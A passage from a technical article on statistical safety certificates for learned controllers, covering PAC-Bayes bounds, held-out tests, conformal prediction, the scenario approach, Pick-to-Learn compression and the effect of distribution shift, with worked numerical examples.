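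> √(2d ln(eN/d)/N) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

With the same N and δ, this is 15 points for d = 10 and 84 points for d = 1,000. For a closed loop, d is also hard to work out, because each run applies the network many times.

*Rademacher complexity* depends on the sampling distribution as well as the class. Each scenario gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and the best match is the controller whose failures line up most closely with the plus signs. The complexity is the average value of that match, and the bound adds twice the complexity, plus Hoeffding's margin, to R̂. A class that can produce any pattern of failures has complexity 1/2, which adds 1 to R̂ and makes the bound vacuous again. Paccagnan and colleagues consider VC and Rademacher-type bounds unsuitable for safety-critical control because they treat the whole class uniformly and are often loose or vacuous. They are promoting a rival method, but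 the numbers above support their view for large networks.

### PAC-Bayes: paying only for the distance travelled

PAC-Bayes bounds, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", don't charge every controller in the class the same price. The engineer first chooses a *prior* π, a probability distribution over the parameters θ, without looking at the data. After training, the engineer chooses a second distribution ρ, the *posterior*, which may depend on the data in any way and need not follow from Bayes' rule. The price depends on how far ρ has moved from π, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

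> KL(ρ‖π) = the average of ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) when θ comes from ρ.

Paccagnan and colleagues quote the best-known version, which goes back to David McAllester. With confidence 1−δ, all posteriors ρ simultaneously satisfy

> E_ρ[R(θ)] ≤ E_ρ[R̂(θ)] + √((KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√N/δ))/(2N)),

where E_ρ is the average over θ drawn from ρ.

The proof separates the part that depends on the data from the part that doesn't. For any function h of the parameters,

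> E_ρ[h(θ)] ≤ KL(ρ‖π) + ln E_π[exp(h(θ))].

Let h(θ) = 2N(R(θ) − R̂(θ))². For any fixed θ, the average of exp(h) over datasets is at most 2√N. The prior π is independent of the data, so this bound still holds after averaging over π, and by Markov's inequality E_π[exp(h)] is at most 2√N/δ with probability at least 1−δ. The right-hand side is then at most KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√N/δ) for every ρ. Since the square of an average never exceeds the average of the squares, dividing by 2N and taking the square root gives McAllester's formula.

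The union bound is nearly a special case. If π is uniform over M candidates and ρ puts all its weight on one of them, KL(ρ‖π) equals ln M. For 10,000 candidates, the margin is 3.8 points, compared with 3.4 for the union bound.

PAC-Bayes improves on the union bound when a broad region of parameters works well. Suppose a network has 10,000 weights, and the prior draws each one from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If training shifts each mean by 0.1 and leaves the spread at 1, the divergence is 50 and the margin is 5.9 points. The union bound gives a margin of 3.3, or 330 points. But the PAC-Bayes bound is useful only if R̂ stays low when the weights carry noise as large as the prior's, and few trained networks could tolerate that much. If the network tolerates only noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the divergence rises to about 18,000 and the margin to 95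 points.

A tight bound therefore depends heavily on a good prior. Engineers often set aside some of the data to train the prior, as Paccagnan and colleagues point out, although one attraction of PAC-Bayes is avoiding such a split.

### From a distribution to one controller

McAllester's bound limits E_ρ[R(θ)], the failure probability of a randomised controller that draws fresh parameters from the posterior ρ for every run. It doesn't directly apply to any single controller. If E_ρ[R(θ)] is 1%, ρ may still give 1% of its weight to controllers that always fail. Using the average of the parameters isn't safer. If half of the controllers, weighted by ρ, steer left around an obstacle and the other half steer right, a controller with the average parameters may drive straight into it.

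Shrinking ρ to a single point doesn't help either, because the divergence from a continuous prior then becomes infinite.

*Single-draw* bounds solve the problem by including the choice of controller in the confidence statement. The engineer draws θ from ρ once and keeps it. Boroujeni and colleagues use such a bound for a cost L between 0 and C. For a constant λ > 0, the following holds with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of both the data and the controller:

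> L(θ) ≤ L̂(θ) + (1/λ)(ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) + ln(1/δ)) + λC²/(8N).

L(θ) is the true mean cost, and L̂(θ) is the average cost over the sample. The recommended value of λ is √(8N ln(1/δ))/C. If training changes nothing, so that ρ = π, the extra terms add up to C√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)), which is Hoeffding's margin. The term (1/λ) ln(ρ(θ)/π(θ)) accounts for learning θ from the same data used to compute L̂(θ).

The posterior that minimises the average of this bound is proportional to π(θ) exp(−λL̂(θ)), so a controller's weight falls exponentially with its cost on the sample. In the robot task, a controller from this method collided in 25 of the 500 new runs (5.0%), compared with 29 (5.8%) for ordinary training. This difference is too small to establish an improvement in safety, but the gap in cost between training and new runs narrowed from 1.35 to 0.43.

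The theorem is hard to apply in this task. With N = 30, δ = 0.1 and a cost between 0 and 1, the margin is 0.20 before any allowance for learning. Boroujeni and colleagues propose computing the bound by averaging over controllers sampled from the prior, but the number of samples their proposition requires grows as e^(2λC), which is about 3 × 10²⁰ in the robot task. They also drew the controller from a small set of trained candidates that only approximates the ideal posterior, and tuned the spread of the prior by cross-validation, which makes the prior depend on data. The bound therefore doesn't strictly cover the robot controller as they built it. On a scalar plant with two controller parameters, they could compute the bound on a grid, and the true cost stayed below it for every controller they sampled.

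### Costs without an upper limit

Hoeffding's inequality needs a bounded quantity, such as the failure indicator, which is always 0 or 1, so it doesn't apply to the quadratic cost that control engineers usually minimise, which has no upper limit. Suppose one run in 100,000 has a cost of a million and all others have a cost of zero. The mean cost is 10, yet 99% of the time 1,000 sampled runs will include no high-cost run and give a sample mean of zero. No formula can recover the true mean from such a sample without an assumption about the tail of the cost distribution.

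One option is to certify a different quantity. Boroujeni and colleagues replace the cost L of a run with C·tanh(L/γ), which grows almost in proportion to L at first and levels off at C for costs well above γ. The certificate then covers this compressed cost, which is virtually the same for a run that costs ten times γ as for one that costs a thousand times γ. Alternatively, engineers can count every run above a cost threshold as a failure and use the exact binomial bound, as Bin Mohaya and colleagues did for their transformer. Paccagnan and colleagues extend this to r thresholds, with confidence 1−rδ, so that the certificate limits the whole distribution of costs.

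Herceg (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control*, keeps the quadratic cost and assumes normally distributed disturbances and a linear plant with known dynamics that runs for a fixed number of steps. He uses system level synthesis, which optimises the map from disturbances to states and inputs instead of feedback gains. The cost of a run is ‖M(α)w‖², where w contains all the run's disturbances and the matrix M is an affine function of a vector α of free parameters.

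The unbounded cost becomes manageable because only one direction of error threatens the certificate. It is false when the sampled costs are too low, so the proof needs the mean of exp(λ(L − ℓ)), where ℓ is the cost of one run and L its mean. Since ℓ is never negative, this exponential can't exceed exp(λL), however heavy the upper tail. For a one-dimensional cost ℓ = y², with y normal with mean zero and variance s, the calculation is short:

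> ln E[exp(λ(s − y²))] = λs − ½ ln(1 + 2λs) ≤ λ²s².

The opposite exponential, exp(λ(ℓ − L)), has an infinite mean once λ reaches 1/(2s). In several dimensions, the sum of the squared eigenvalues of the trajectory's covariance matrix takes the place of s². Let K be the average of this sum over the posterior. After optimising λ, Herceg obtains the margin

> 2√(K(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(N/δ))/(N−1)).

K, which measures how strongly the closed loop amplifies disturbances, replaces the fixed range of the cost in the bound. The rate is still 1/√N, apart from the logarithm.

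The quadratic cost is also convex in α, so the controller at the posterior mean has an expected cost no higher than that of a randomly drawn one. Herceg can therefore certify a single deterministic controller, with a small correction for the difference between the sampled and true curvature of the cost. The argument works for averages of the closed-loop response but not for averages of feedback gains, and no similar argument applies to failure probabilities.

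He tested the method on a double integrator, a plant with position and velocity as its two states, over ten steps. The response has 110 free parameters. The table shows averages over 20 repetitions. The right-hand column gives the value the certificate would take if the disturbance covariance were known exactly.

| Sampled runs | Cost on 5,000 new runs | Certificate | Certificate with known covariance |
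|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.22 | 97.51 | 10.52 |
| 20 | 3.23 | 44.48 | 8.23 |
| 40 | 3.24 | 22.57 | 6.73 |
| 100 | 3.23 | 11.19 | 5.52 |
| 400 | 3.18 | 5.68 | 4.36 |

The certificate is 30 times the actual cost at 10 runs and 1.8 times at 400. With few runs, most of the excess comes from the unknown covariance. Herceg estimates it from the sample and adds an allowance for error, which at 10 runs is more than five times the true variance. The allowance requires an upper limit on that variance, which he set to the true value in the experiment. In practice the engineer would have to guess a higher limit, which would make the certificate looser. He doesn't give the δ for these figures.

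Minimising even a very loose certificate produced good controllers. With 10 runs, minimising the sampled cost alone gave an average cost of 164 on new runs. Adding a standard penalty on large parameters reduced this to 4.96, still well above the PAC-Bayes controller's 3.22. With 400 runs, all three methods performed about equally well.

A bound on mean cost gives little information about rare failures. By Markov's inequality, a mean of at most 5.68 implies that at most 1% of runs have a cost above 568, which is almost 180 times the actual average. An engineer who cares about a particular limit will learn more by counting how often runs violate it.

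### Held-out tests

The most direct way to restore the guarantee is to test the controller on scenarios not used in training. Given the training data, the controller is fixed, so the exact binomial bound applies regardless of network size or training method, and it requires no prior or posterior. For the robot controller with 25 collisions in 500 new runs, the bound gives R ≤ 6.9% at 95% confidence.

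Data withheld for the test can't be used for training. If a team has 10,000 scenarios and withholds 2,000, a failure-free test gives R ≤ 0.69% at δ = 10⁻⁶. Withholding 5,000 lowers the bound to 0.28% but leaves less data for training, which may raise the true risk. A team with a fast simulator can largely avoid this tradeoff by generating new test scenarios. The tradeoff can be severe for flight tests or clinical data. PAC-Bayes bounds and the compression bounds of Paccagnan and colleagues are most useful in those cases, because they use the training data itself for certification.

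### Split conformal prediction

A held-out test counts how often the controller breaks a chosen limit, whereas *split conformal prediction* finds the limit that a chosen number of held-out runs exceed. The engineer gives each held-out run a score, such as the InnoCube satellite's highest turning rate during a manoeuvre, and sorts the scores. If all runs come from the same distribution, the score of a new run is equally likely to take any position among the old ones. With 1,000 calibration runs, the new score exceeds the tenth-highest score with probability 10/1001, or about 1.0%.

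This figure is an average over calibration sets, so it does not certify that R ≤ ε with confidence 1−δ. In nearly half of all calibration sets of this size, the probability of exceeding the tenth-highest score is above 1.0%. To get a bound at 95% confidence, the engineer has to solve the binomial equation with k = 9, the number of runs above that score, which gives 1.6%.

The same equation appears in *scenario optimisation*, a method from control engineering that optimises a design subject to sampled constraints. Lin and Bansal (2023) proved the connection to conformal prediction in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*. The relevant scenario problem is to find the smallest number g such that the score is at most g in every sampled scenario except the k highest, which the engineer may discard. The solution is the highest remaining score,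 which is exactly the conformal limit. A known theorem on scenario problems with discarded constraints then gives the binomial equation. So for a single threshold, the conformal bound, the scenario bound and the held-out test all give the same number.

They applied the result to three simulated cars that must not collide, a closed loop with nine state variables. A neural network had learned which starting states are safe and how to steer from them. Of 3,684,118 runs from random starting states in the supposedly safe set, 731 ended in a collision. The exact bound puts the unsafe share of the set at no more than 0.021%, with 90% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would have given 0.076%. This closed loop has one more state variable than the robot arm that Wei and colleagues verified by proof. However, the certificate covers only random starting states without disturbances, and a few of those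 states may still lead to a crash.

The conformal argument requires the position in the ranking to be chosen before the data arrive, as Paccagnan and colleagues specify, but Lin and Bansal set it by the number of collisions they observed. Their final bound is still correct for a fixed set of states because it is the same as the exact binomial bound, which allows for an observed count.

Their earlier method could certify only sets with no observed collisions. Tolerating a few was worthwhile because, with δ = 10⁻¹⁶, it enlarged the certified set by 45% while lowering the certified safety level from 99.999% to 99.974%. An engineer who tests many sets on the same runs and keeps the largest one that passes is again choosing after seeing the data, so the union bound applies. With 1,000 sets, δ rises from 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³, which is still negligible.

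## Training and certifying on the same scenarios

Control engineers can use every scenario for the design instead of holding some out for a test. They then count the scenarios that the finished design depends on, and a lower count gives a lower bound on the true risk.

### The scenario approach

Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed the scenario approach in the mid-2000s for robust design problems. Such a problem asks for the cheapest parameters θ that satisfy f(θ, q) ≤ 0 for every q in an uncertainty set, which usually means infinitely many constraints. The scenario approach keeps only N of them, one for each sampled scenario:

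> minimise cᵀθ subject to f(θ, qᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N,

where cᵀθ is the cost. If f is convex in θ, standard solvers find the best θ reliably.

For example, in the scalar plant x(t+1) = (1.2 + Δ)x(t) + u(t) with u(t) = −Kx(t), each step multiplies the state by 1.2 + Δ − K. The engineer draws 1,000 values of Δ and chooses K and g to minimize g subject to |1.2 + Δᵢ − K| ≤ g for every draw. The best K centers the range of sampled multipliers on zero, so the smallest and largest sampled Δ determine K and g, and deleting the other 998 draws would change neither.

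In a convex problem with d decision variables (d is not the VC dimension here), at most d scenarios determine the solution. This follows from Helly's theorem: if a finite number of convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d+1 of them have no point in common. Each of the N scenarios allows a convex set of designs, and the designs with a lower objective value than the optimum form another. These N+1 sets have no common point, because such a point would be a better solution, so some d+1 of them have no common point. The set of better designs must be one of these d+1, since the optimum lies in every scenario's set. The other d sets therefore rule out every better design on their own. Engineers call a scenario a *support constraint* if removing it would lower the optimal value, and there can be at most d of them.

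If N+1 scenarios are drawn and one is set aside at random, the design based on the other N can violate the held-out scenario only if that scenario is a support constraint of the problem with all N+1. The probability of setting aside a support constraint is at most d/(N+1), so the true risk, averaged over datasets, is also at most d/(N+1). For the scalar plant, the average is 2/1001, or about 0.2%.

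Campi and Simone Garatti proved the full bound in 2008. Take a problem in which exactly d scenarios always determine the solution, and let v be the true risk of a design based on d scenarios alone. That design also solves the problem with N scenarios if it satisfies the other N−d, which has probability (1−v)ᴺ⁻ᵈ. One of the C(N, d) groups of d scenarios must be the right one, so

> C(N, d) · E[(1−v)ᴺ⁻ᵈ] = 1 for every N ≥ d.

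Only one distribution of v satisfies all these equations, namely Pr(v ≤ ε) = εᵈ. Integrating (1−v)ᴺ⁻ᵈ over the values of v above ε then gives the probability that the true risk exceeds ε. Setting it equal to δ yields the equation for the bound:

> Σᵢ₌₀ᵈ⁻¹ C(N, i) εⁱ (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ = δ.

This is also the equation for a held-out test of N scenarios with d−1 failures. It holds for every sampling distribution, and the guarantee is at least as good for problems with fewer support constraints. For the scalar plant, it gives ε = 0.47% at 95% confidence. A violation means only that the multiplier exceeds g, which is about 0.8, so the plant would still be stable. The calculated K is very close to 1.2, the gain that already had a worst-case guarantee on the whole interval.

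A simpler condition is enough to guarantee R ≤ ε with confidence 1−δ:

> N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + d).

For ε = 1%, δ = 10⁻⁶ and d = 10, this is 200 × (13.8 + 10), or 4,764 scenarios after rounding up. Calafiore replaces d with d−1, which lowers the number to 4,564, and the exact equation gives about 3,260. A fixed controller would need 1,375 scenarios without a failure for the same certificate. By the exact equation, optimising ten variables on the certification data therefore requires about 2.4 times as many scenarios.

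Thousands of matrix inequalities can be too many for a solver, so Calafiore proposes solving a smaller problem and repeating it when the result is poor. With about 1,050 scenarios in the same example, each attempt has at least a 60% chance of reaching R ≤ 1%. With a perfect test of whether an attempt succeeded, the expected number of attempts would be at most 1.67, and 23 attempts would be enough with probability above 1 − 10⁻⁹. In practice, each result has to be checked on a batch of fresh scenarios, so the method needs a test set again.

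### Why the convex bound fails for neural networks

The required N grows in proportion to d. At the same ε and δ, Boroujeni and colleagues' 864-parameter robot controller would need about 176,000 scenarios. A network with 10,000 weights would need about two million, and each scenario would be a constraint in a single optimisation problem.

Even then the bound would not be valid, because Helly's theorem requires convex sets. Suppose a design has one parameter θ between 0 and 2, and the aim is to make θ as small as possible. Each scenario rules out a short interval of values. If ten intervals cover everything from 0 to 1 and none of them is redundant, the best remaining value is θ = 1, and deleting any of the ten scenarios would allow a smaller one. All ten are therefore support constraints, although d is 1, and with narrower intervals there could be a thousand.

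### Counting after the design

In Campi and Garatti's *wait-and-judge* method, the engineer solves the problem first, counts the scenarios that determined the solution, and calculates the bound from that count, k, instead of from d. Since k isn't known in advance, the bound has to hold for all possible values of k at once, which makes it slightly looser than if k had been fixed beforehand.

*Scenario Approach with Post-Design Certification of User-Specified Properties* (Carè, Campi and Garatti, 2026) illustrates the gain with an aircraft example. It uses 2,000 scenarios to design a linear controller for the sideways motion of an aircraft whose model has seven uncertain coefficients. The controller and the matrix P of the common Lyapunov function together have 18 free variables. Only four scenarios determined the solution, and the method bounds the probability that a new aircraft violates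 the design inequality at 1.53%, with δ = 10⁻⁷. The convex bound with d = 18 would have given 2.4%.

Support constraints are harder to count without convexity. If two scenarios in the interval example rule out the same values, deleting either one alone changes nothing, so neither is a support constraint. Yet the solution depends on having at least one of them. Early versions of the theory excluded such cases with an assumption called *non-degeneracy*. *The risk of making decisions from data* (Garatti and Campi, 2021) points out that this assumption hardly applies to non-convex problems and extends the theory beyond it. In the extended theory, the count k is the size of the smallest group of scenarios that reproduces the solution on its own.

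The theory still doesn't cover ordinary network training, because it requires that a new scenario leave the design unchanged if the design already satisfies that scenario. Gradient descent on the average cost adjusts the weights for every scenario, including those the controller handles well. Its result usually depends on all N scenarios, and for k = N the bound is 100%.

### What compression alone gives

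Learning theorists have studied the same idea since the 1980s under the name *sample compression*. A training method compresses the data if k of the N scenarios are enough to reproduce its output. For any particular group of k scenarios, the other N−k did not influence the controller built from it, so they act as a held-out test. A controller with risk above ε passes that test with probability at most (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. The data decide which group counts, so the engineer needs a union bound over all C(N, k) groups and the N possible values of k:

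> C(N, k) (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = δ/N.

The number of groups makes the bound loose. For N = 10,000, k = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶, it is 1.0%, about three times the 0.34% bound for a held-out test with ten failures.

### Pick-to-Learn

Until recently, as *Sample Compression for Self Certified Continual Learning* (2025) notes, no compression scheme existed for deep neural networks. Pick-to-Learn, which dates from 2024, turns any training method into one. Paccagnan and colleagues adapted it to control. It needs a training method, a safety property and a rule that ranks violations by severity. It then works as follows:

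1. Start with an initial controller and an empty training list T.
2. Run the current controller in every scenario outside T, and stop if none of them violates the property.
3. Otherwise, move the scenario with the worst violation into T.
4. Retrain the controller on T alone and go back to step 2.

The initial controller must not depend on the N scenarios, so Paccagnan and colleagues set aside a small part of the data to produce it. Retraining can start from the previous weights, which saves time. If the method uses random numbers, fixing the seed beforehand makes the controller a function of T alone. A scenario that the controller already handles well never enters T, so it doesn't affect the weights.

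The guarantee depends on the *preference property*. A selection rule has this property if, having selected a list T from the full data, it also selects T from every subset of the data that contains T. *Preferent Compression Bounds Are Tight* (Paccagnan and Tirlea, 2026) describes this informally as a rule that cannot "change its mind". The algorithm here has the property because deleting scenarios it never selected leaves the worst violation at each step unchanged, since the scenario that produced it is still there. The algorithm therefore selects the same T and stops at the same point.

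The theorem covers every sampling distribution and every training method. If the algorithm stops with k scenarios in T, then with confidence 1−δ the true risk is at most the ε that solves

> C(N, k) (1−ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ = (δ/N) · Σₘ₌ₖᴺ⁻¹ C(m, k) (1−ε)ᵐ⁻ᵏ.

For k = N the bound is 100%. The equation differs from the one for ordinary compression only by the sum on the right, which can be very large. The table shows the effect for N = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶. In the second column, k is the number of failures in a held-out test, and in the others it is the number of scenarios that determined the controller.

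| k | Held-out test | Pick-to-Learn | Ordinary compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14% | 0.17% | 0.23% |
| 10 | 0.34% | 0.39% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.7% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 11.5% | 11.8% | 30% |

Each selected scenario loosens the bound about as much as a failure would in a held-out test of the same size. The size of the network doesn't appear in the bound. The certificate improves if the algorithm needs fewer steps to reach zero errors (*Sample Compression Unleashed*, 2024). A large network can therefore have a tight bound if it learns the task from a few hard scenarios, and a small one may have a poor bound.

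### Why the preference property tightens the bound

Campi and Garatti derived the theorem in *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023), and Paccagnan and Tirlea found a shorter proof. They work with φ, the probability that adding a new scenario to T would change the selection. The true risk can't exceed φ, because a new scenario that violates the property would keep the algorithm from stopping at T.

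Let εₖ be the bound on φ when the algorithm selects k scenarios. Let p(k, m) be the probability that the algorithm, given only the first m scenarios, selects exactly the first k of them and φ is above εₖ. For a fixed m, every group of k scenarios has this same probability of being the one selected with φ above εₖ, so the probability that φ exceeds its bound is the sum of C(m, k) p(k, m) over k. This sum is at most 1 because it is a probability.

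The preference property links different values of m. The algorithm can select the first k out of m+1 scenarios only if it also selects them out of the first m, and if scenario m+1 doesn't change that selection. When φ is above εₖ, the second condition has a probability below 1−εₖ, so

> p(k, m+1) ≤ (1−εₖ) p(k, m).

A selection rule that often gave false certificates with N scenarios would therefore do so even more often with fewer. But for each number of scenarios m from 0 to N−1, the total probability is at most 1, so these totals sum to at most N. Substituting the equation for εₖ into this limit shows that the probability of a false certificate with N scenarios is at most δ. Ordinary compression has no such link between dataset sizes, so its bound is much looser.

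Paccagnan and Tirlea also proved that the formula is tight, using a rule that sorts random numbers and keeps the smallest ones up to certain thresholds. The rule's rate of false certificates can be made arbitrarily close to δ. Lowering the bound for some values of k therefore requires raising it for others, unless one makes assumptions beyond preference.

Garatti and Campi (2026) make such a trade in *Learning by Compression*. They show that the true risk is at most k/N plus a margin of order 1/√N that is the same for every k, whereas the older formula's largest margins are of order √(ln N/N). In this sense, the margin shrinks at the same rate as it would if the data had not also been used for learning. The improvement matters when k is a large share of N. For small k the older formula is better, because a margin that covers every k must also cover a fixed controller that fails half the time.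 At N = 10,000 and δ = 10⁻⁶, covering that controller requires a margin of about 2.4 percentage points, while the older formula's margin at k = 10 is 0.29 points.

Garatti and Campi also prove that the term k/N can't be avoided for any confidence above 50%. If a task is so varied that training needs a fifth of the scenarios, the certificate will never fall below 20%. The engineer can stop the algorithm early, but must then add to k the number of scenarios outside T that still violate the property.

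### Three experiments

Paccagnan and colleagues tested the method in simulation on several tasks, including H₂ control of plants with random parameters. The three tests below compare it with different competing methods.

The first task was to predict where a Duffing oscillator, a nonlinear system with two states and a periodic driving force, would be after 100 time units. Each method had to use 2,000 sampled end states to construct a region that would contain a new end state with high probability. A smaller region is more useful because it lets an engineer rule out more dangerous states. Pick-to-Learn used 200 of the samples for its initial region. Its bound on the probability that a new end state would fall outside the final region averaged 3.4% over 20,000 repetitions, with δ = 0.01. By the formula, this corresponds to selecting 36 or 37 of the other 1,800 samples.

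For the same bound, the median region had an area of 0.362 with Pick-to-Learn, 0.410 with conformal prediction and 0.406 with a held-out test. The other two methods were allowed to keep the smallest region from nine ways of splitting the data, which strictly speaking lowers their confidence from 99% to 91%. Pick-to-Learn's region was still about 12% smaller than conformal prediction's, and its actual miss rate was lower. *Active Calibration of Reachable Sets Using Approximate Pick-to-Learn* (2026) has since adapted the algorithm to active learning, using an approximate ranking of the data points.

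The second task was control of a linear plant with one state, using a controller with two parameters. This is the scalar plant on which Boroujeni and colleagues had computed their PAC-Bayes bound. A run counted as a failure if its cost over the time horizon exceeded 4. With N = 128 sampled runs, the averages over 10,000 repetitions were:

| | Pick-to-Learn | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on the failure probability | 0.294 | 0.353 |
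| Actual failure probability | 0.164 | 0.179 |

One run went into the initial controller, and a bound of 0.294 corresponds to about 21 selected runs out of the remaining 127. That share, 16.5%, is almost equal to the actual risk of 0.164, so nearly all of the gap between the risk and the bound is the margin for a small sample.

In the third task, a simulated drone with six state variables had to reach a target region through gusty wind without entering forbidden areas. Each scenario was one sequence of 64 gusts. The rival method divides the state space into cells and uses the data to estimate a range for each probability of moving between cells. It chooses the controller with the highest worst-case success rate across all models within those ranges. The ranges have to be wide for all of them to be valid with high confidence. Pick-to-Learn used the same method for training but with much narrower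 ranges, because its certificate doesn't depend on the ranges. With 50 scenarios and δ = 0.008, Pick-to-Learn certified a success probability above 64% on average, compared with 38% for the rival method.

Only the oscillator experiment includes a held-out test. For the drone, a held-out test on 25 of the 50 gust sequences would also have certified at least 64% success if the controller had failed on no more than three of them. Pick-to-Learn's advantage over the cell-based method therefore doesn't establish that it beats held-out testing, the simplest alternative, on the drone task.

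The controllers in the second and third tasks are not neural networks, but Paccagnan and colleagues also applied the method to a network for the two-robot task of Boroujeni and colleagues. The resulting certificate bounds the probability that the cost exceeds 50, but it does not count collisions separately.

### What these levels mean for safety

None of the three certificates would justify using a controller where a failure could injure someone. A bound of 3.4% allows one miss in 29 runs, and a certified success rate of 64% allows the drone to fail more than one mission in three. The actual failure rates may be much lower, but the certificates don't prove that. With only 50 scenarios, a better controller would not have helped much, because the bound on failure would have been 12.7% even if the initial controller had passed every remaining scenario.

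Much lower bounds need much more data. To certify R ≤ 0.1% at δ = 10⁻⁶, Pick-to-Learn needs about 16,600 scenarios if it selects none, and about 39,000 if it selects ten. An engineer who can simulate that many can use a held-out test instead. In the oscillator experiment, Paccagnan and colleagues drew 500,000 new end states to measure the actual miss rates. Certifying with those states would have given a bound within about 0.05 percentage points of the observed rate. Pick-to-Learn is useful when data are scarce and a bound of a few per cent is acceptable. However, an engineer who tries several training methods on the same data has to divide δ among them.

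### Certifying properties that the design ignored

A design often optimises one property when the user also cares about another. Carè and colleagues showed how to certify the second property afterwards without new data. The engineer counts the scenarios that determined the design and every other scenario in which the second property fails, then calculates the bound from the total.

For the aircraft, the design limited the cost of a manoeuvre to 12.04. Carè and colleagues then asked how often the cost would stay below 9.63, which is 20% lower. Their test for this failed in 71 scenarios, and adding the four scenarios that determined the design gives a count of at most 75. The probability of exceeding the lower limit is therefore at most 6.94%, again with δ = 10⁻⁷.

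Under the non-degeneracy assumption, the count also gives a lower bound on the risk, which can show that a design is inadequate. In another example, a controller for an inverted pendulum was designed with a shortcut that targets the coefficients of an equation instead of the desired speed and damping. With 2,000 scenarios, the bounds on the share of pendulums that would miss the speed or damping target were 5.1% and 13.6%. Allowing the pendulum about 75% longer to settle lowers the upper bound to 2.2%.

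Repeating the calculation for a grid of limits bounds the whole distribution of a performance index, and can enclose it between two curves. The bounds at the grid points also cover the values between them, because the probability of staying below a limit never falls as the limit rises. The cost thresholds of Paccagnan and colleagues also bound the whole distribution, but only from one side.

Carè and colleagues demonstrated this on a plant with two states and a randomly varying matrix. From 1,000 scenarios, they computed a fixed sequence of five inputs that should bring the state close to zero. A cautious design kept the final deviation within 0.15 in every scenario. A relaxed design lowered the limit to 0.07, but the deviation exceeded it in 18 scenarios. They bounded the distribution of the final deviation with curves computed at 100 grid points, using δ = 10⁻⁷ for each, so the curves hold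 jointly with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁵. Most final deviations are above 0.05 under the cautious design and below it under the relaxed one. In a check with 100,000 new scenarios, the distributions for both designs lay between the curves.

The grid ended at each design's own limit, so for the relaxed design the curves bound how often the deviation exceeds 0.07 but not by how much. An engineer concerned about large deviations would have to extend the grid to higher values.

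## What the certificate assumes about the data

The bounds in the last two sections hold for any network and any sampling distribution. Statisticians call such bounds *distribution-free*, which means, as Paccagnan and colleagues explain in a footnote, that nobody has to know the distribution that generated the data. But the N scenarios must be drawn independently from a single distribution, and every scenario the controller later encounters in service must come from that same distribution.

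### When deployment differs from the sample

Every proof so far starts from R, the controller's failure probability under the distribution that produced the sample, and calculates the probability of a misleadingly good sample. Under a different distribution, the controller can have a different failure probability, and the sample bounds that probability only to the extent that the two distributions are similar.

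*Total variation distance* measures the disagreement. For a sampling distribution P and a deployment distribution D, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event:

> τ = max over events A of |P(A) − D(A)|.

"The controller fails" is one such event, so

> R_D ≤ R_P + τ.

*Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) gives a short proof for any loss between 0 and 1. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves the same result for conformal limits, where the shift is added to the usual 1/√N margin.

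With τ = 1%, a certificate of R ≤ 0.1% guarantees only R ≤ 1.1% in deployment, which is eleven times the certified limit. For example, a vehicle controller might fail in 0.1% of runs in a simulator that never includes ice. If 1% of real runs take place on ice and the controller always fails there, the real risk is about 1.1%, which is essentially the worst case.

The scalar controller u = −x, with its certificate of R ≤ 0.3% for |Δ| ≤ 0.8008, is a milder case. If the factory's tolerance widens to |Δ| ≤ 0.81, the total variation distance is 1.1%. The risk rises from 0.05% to 0.62%, so the certificate is false. The risk stays below the total variation bound of 1.2% because half of the new values are negative, and the controller can handle those.

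*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) points out that claims about a rare condition are even more fragile. Suppose that 2% of landings happen in strong crosswind, and a certificate limits the failure rate among those to 0.5%. A shift of τ = 1% can then make half of the crosswind landings fail.

Adding τ to the certificate would be a simple repair if τ were known. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) calls estimating it impractical without access to the two probability densities. An engineer could observe the deployment instead, but would need about 3,000 observations to rule out, at 95% confidence, an overlooked condition with a frequency of 0.1%. If those observations were 3,000 real runs without a failure, they would certify R ≤ 0.1% directly.

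Reweighting works better when the engineer knows what has changed. Suppose 100 of the simulator's 10,000 scenarios include ice, and the controller passes all 10,000. The certificate is R ≤ 0.03% at 95% confidence. If 20% of real runs are icy, the engineer can bound R separately for runs with and without ice, at 97.5% confidence each, and average the two bounds with weights of 20% and 80%. The 100 icy scenarios support only R ≤ 3.6% on ice, so the combined bound is 0.75%, about 25 times the original.

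Reweighting the data can correct for a change in how often each situation occurs, but not for a change in the outcome of the same situation, for example because the brakes have worn. *Available Guardrails* (2026) measured both kinds of change on classifiers that decline to answer when they are unsure. When 30% of requests fell outside the classifier's subject, the share of correct answers dropped to 75.3%. Exact reweighting brought it back to 93.5%, but the classifier then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting could not help when the correct answers changed while the requests looked the same. Recalibrating with fresh labels corrected for a 5% change of this kind but eliminated roughly half the answers, and at 10% the recalibrated classifier declined every request. Monitoring detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

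Engineers can also sample a wider range of conditions than they expect in deployment. *BOKBO (Best of K Bad Options)* (2026) calibrated a rule that makes a robot abstain from risky actions, with a limit of 5% on violations. The limit held for new objects and a new set of tasks. Violations exceeded it once the noise parameter left the calibrated range, with a median rate of 5.4% at a noise level of 0.21, 8.7% at 0.25 and 11.2% at 0.30. The paper recommends calibrating up to 0.20 for a deployment that should stay below 0.15. A wider range loosens the certificate even if the extra noise never occurs, because the harder scenarios produce more failures during calibration.

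### A bound with a radius

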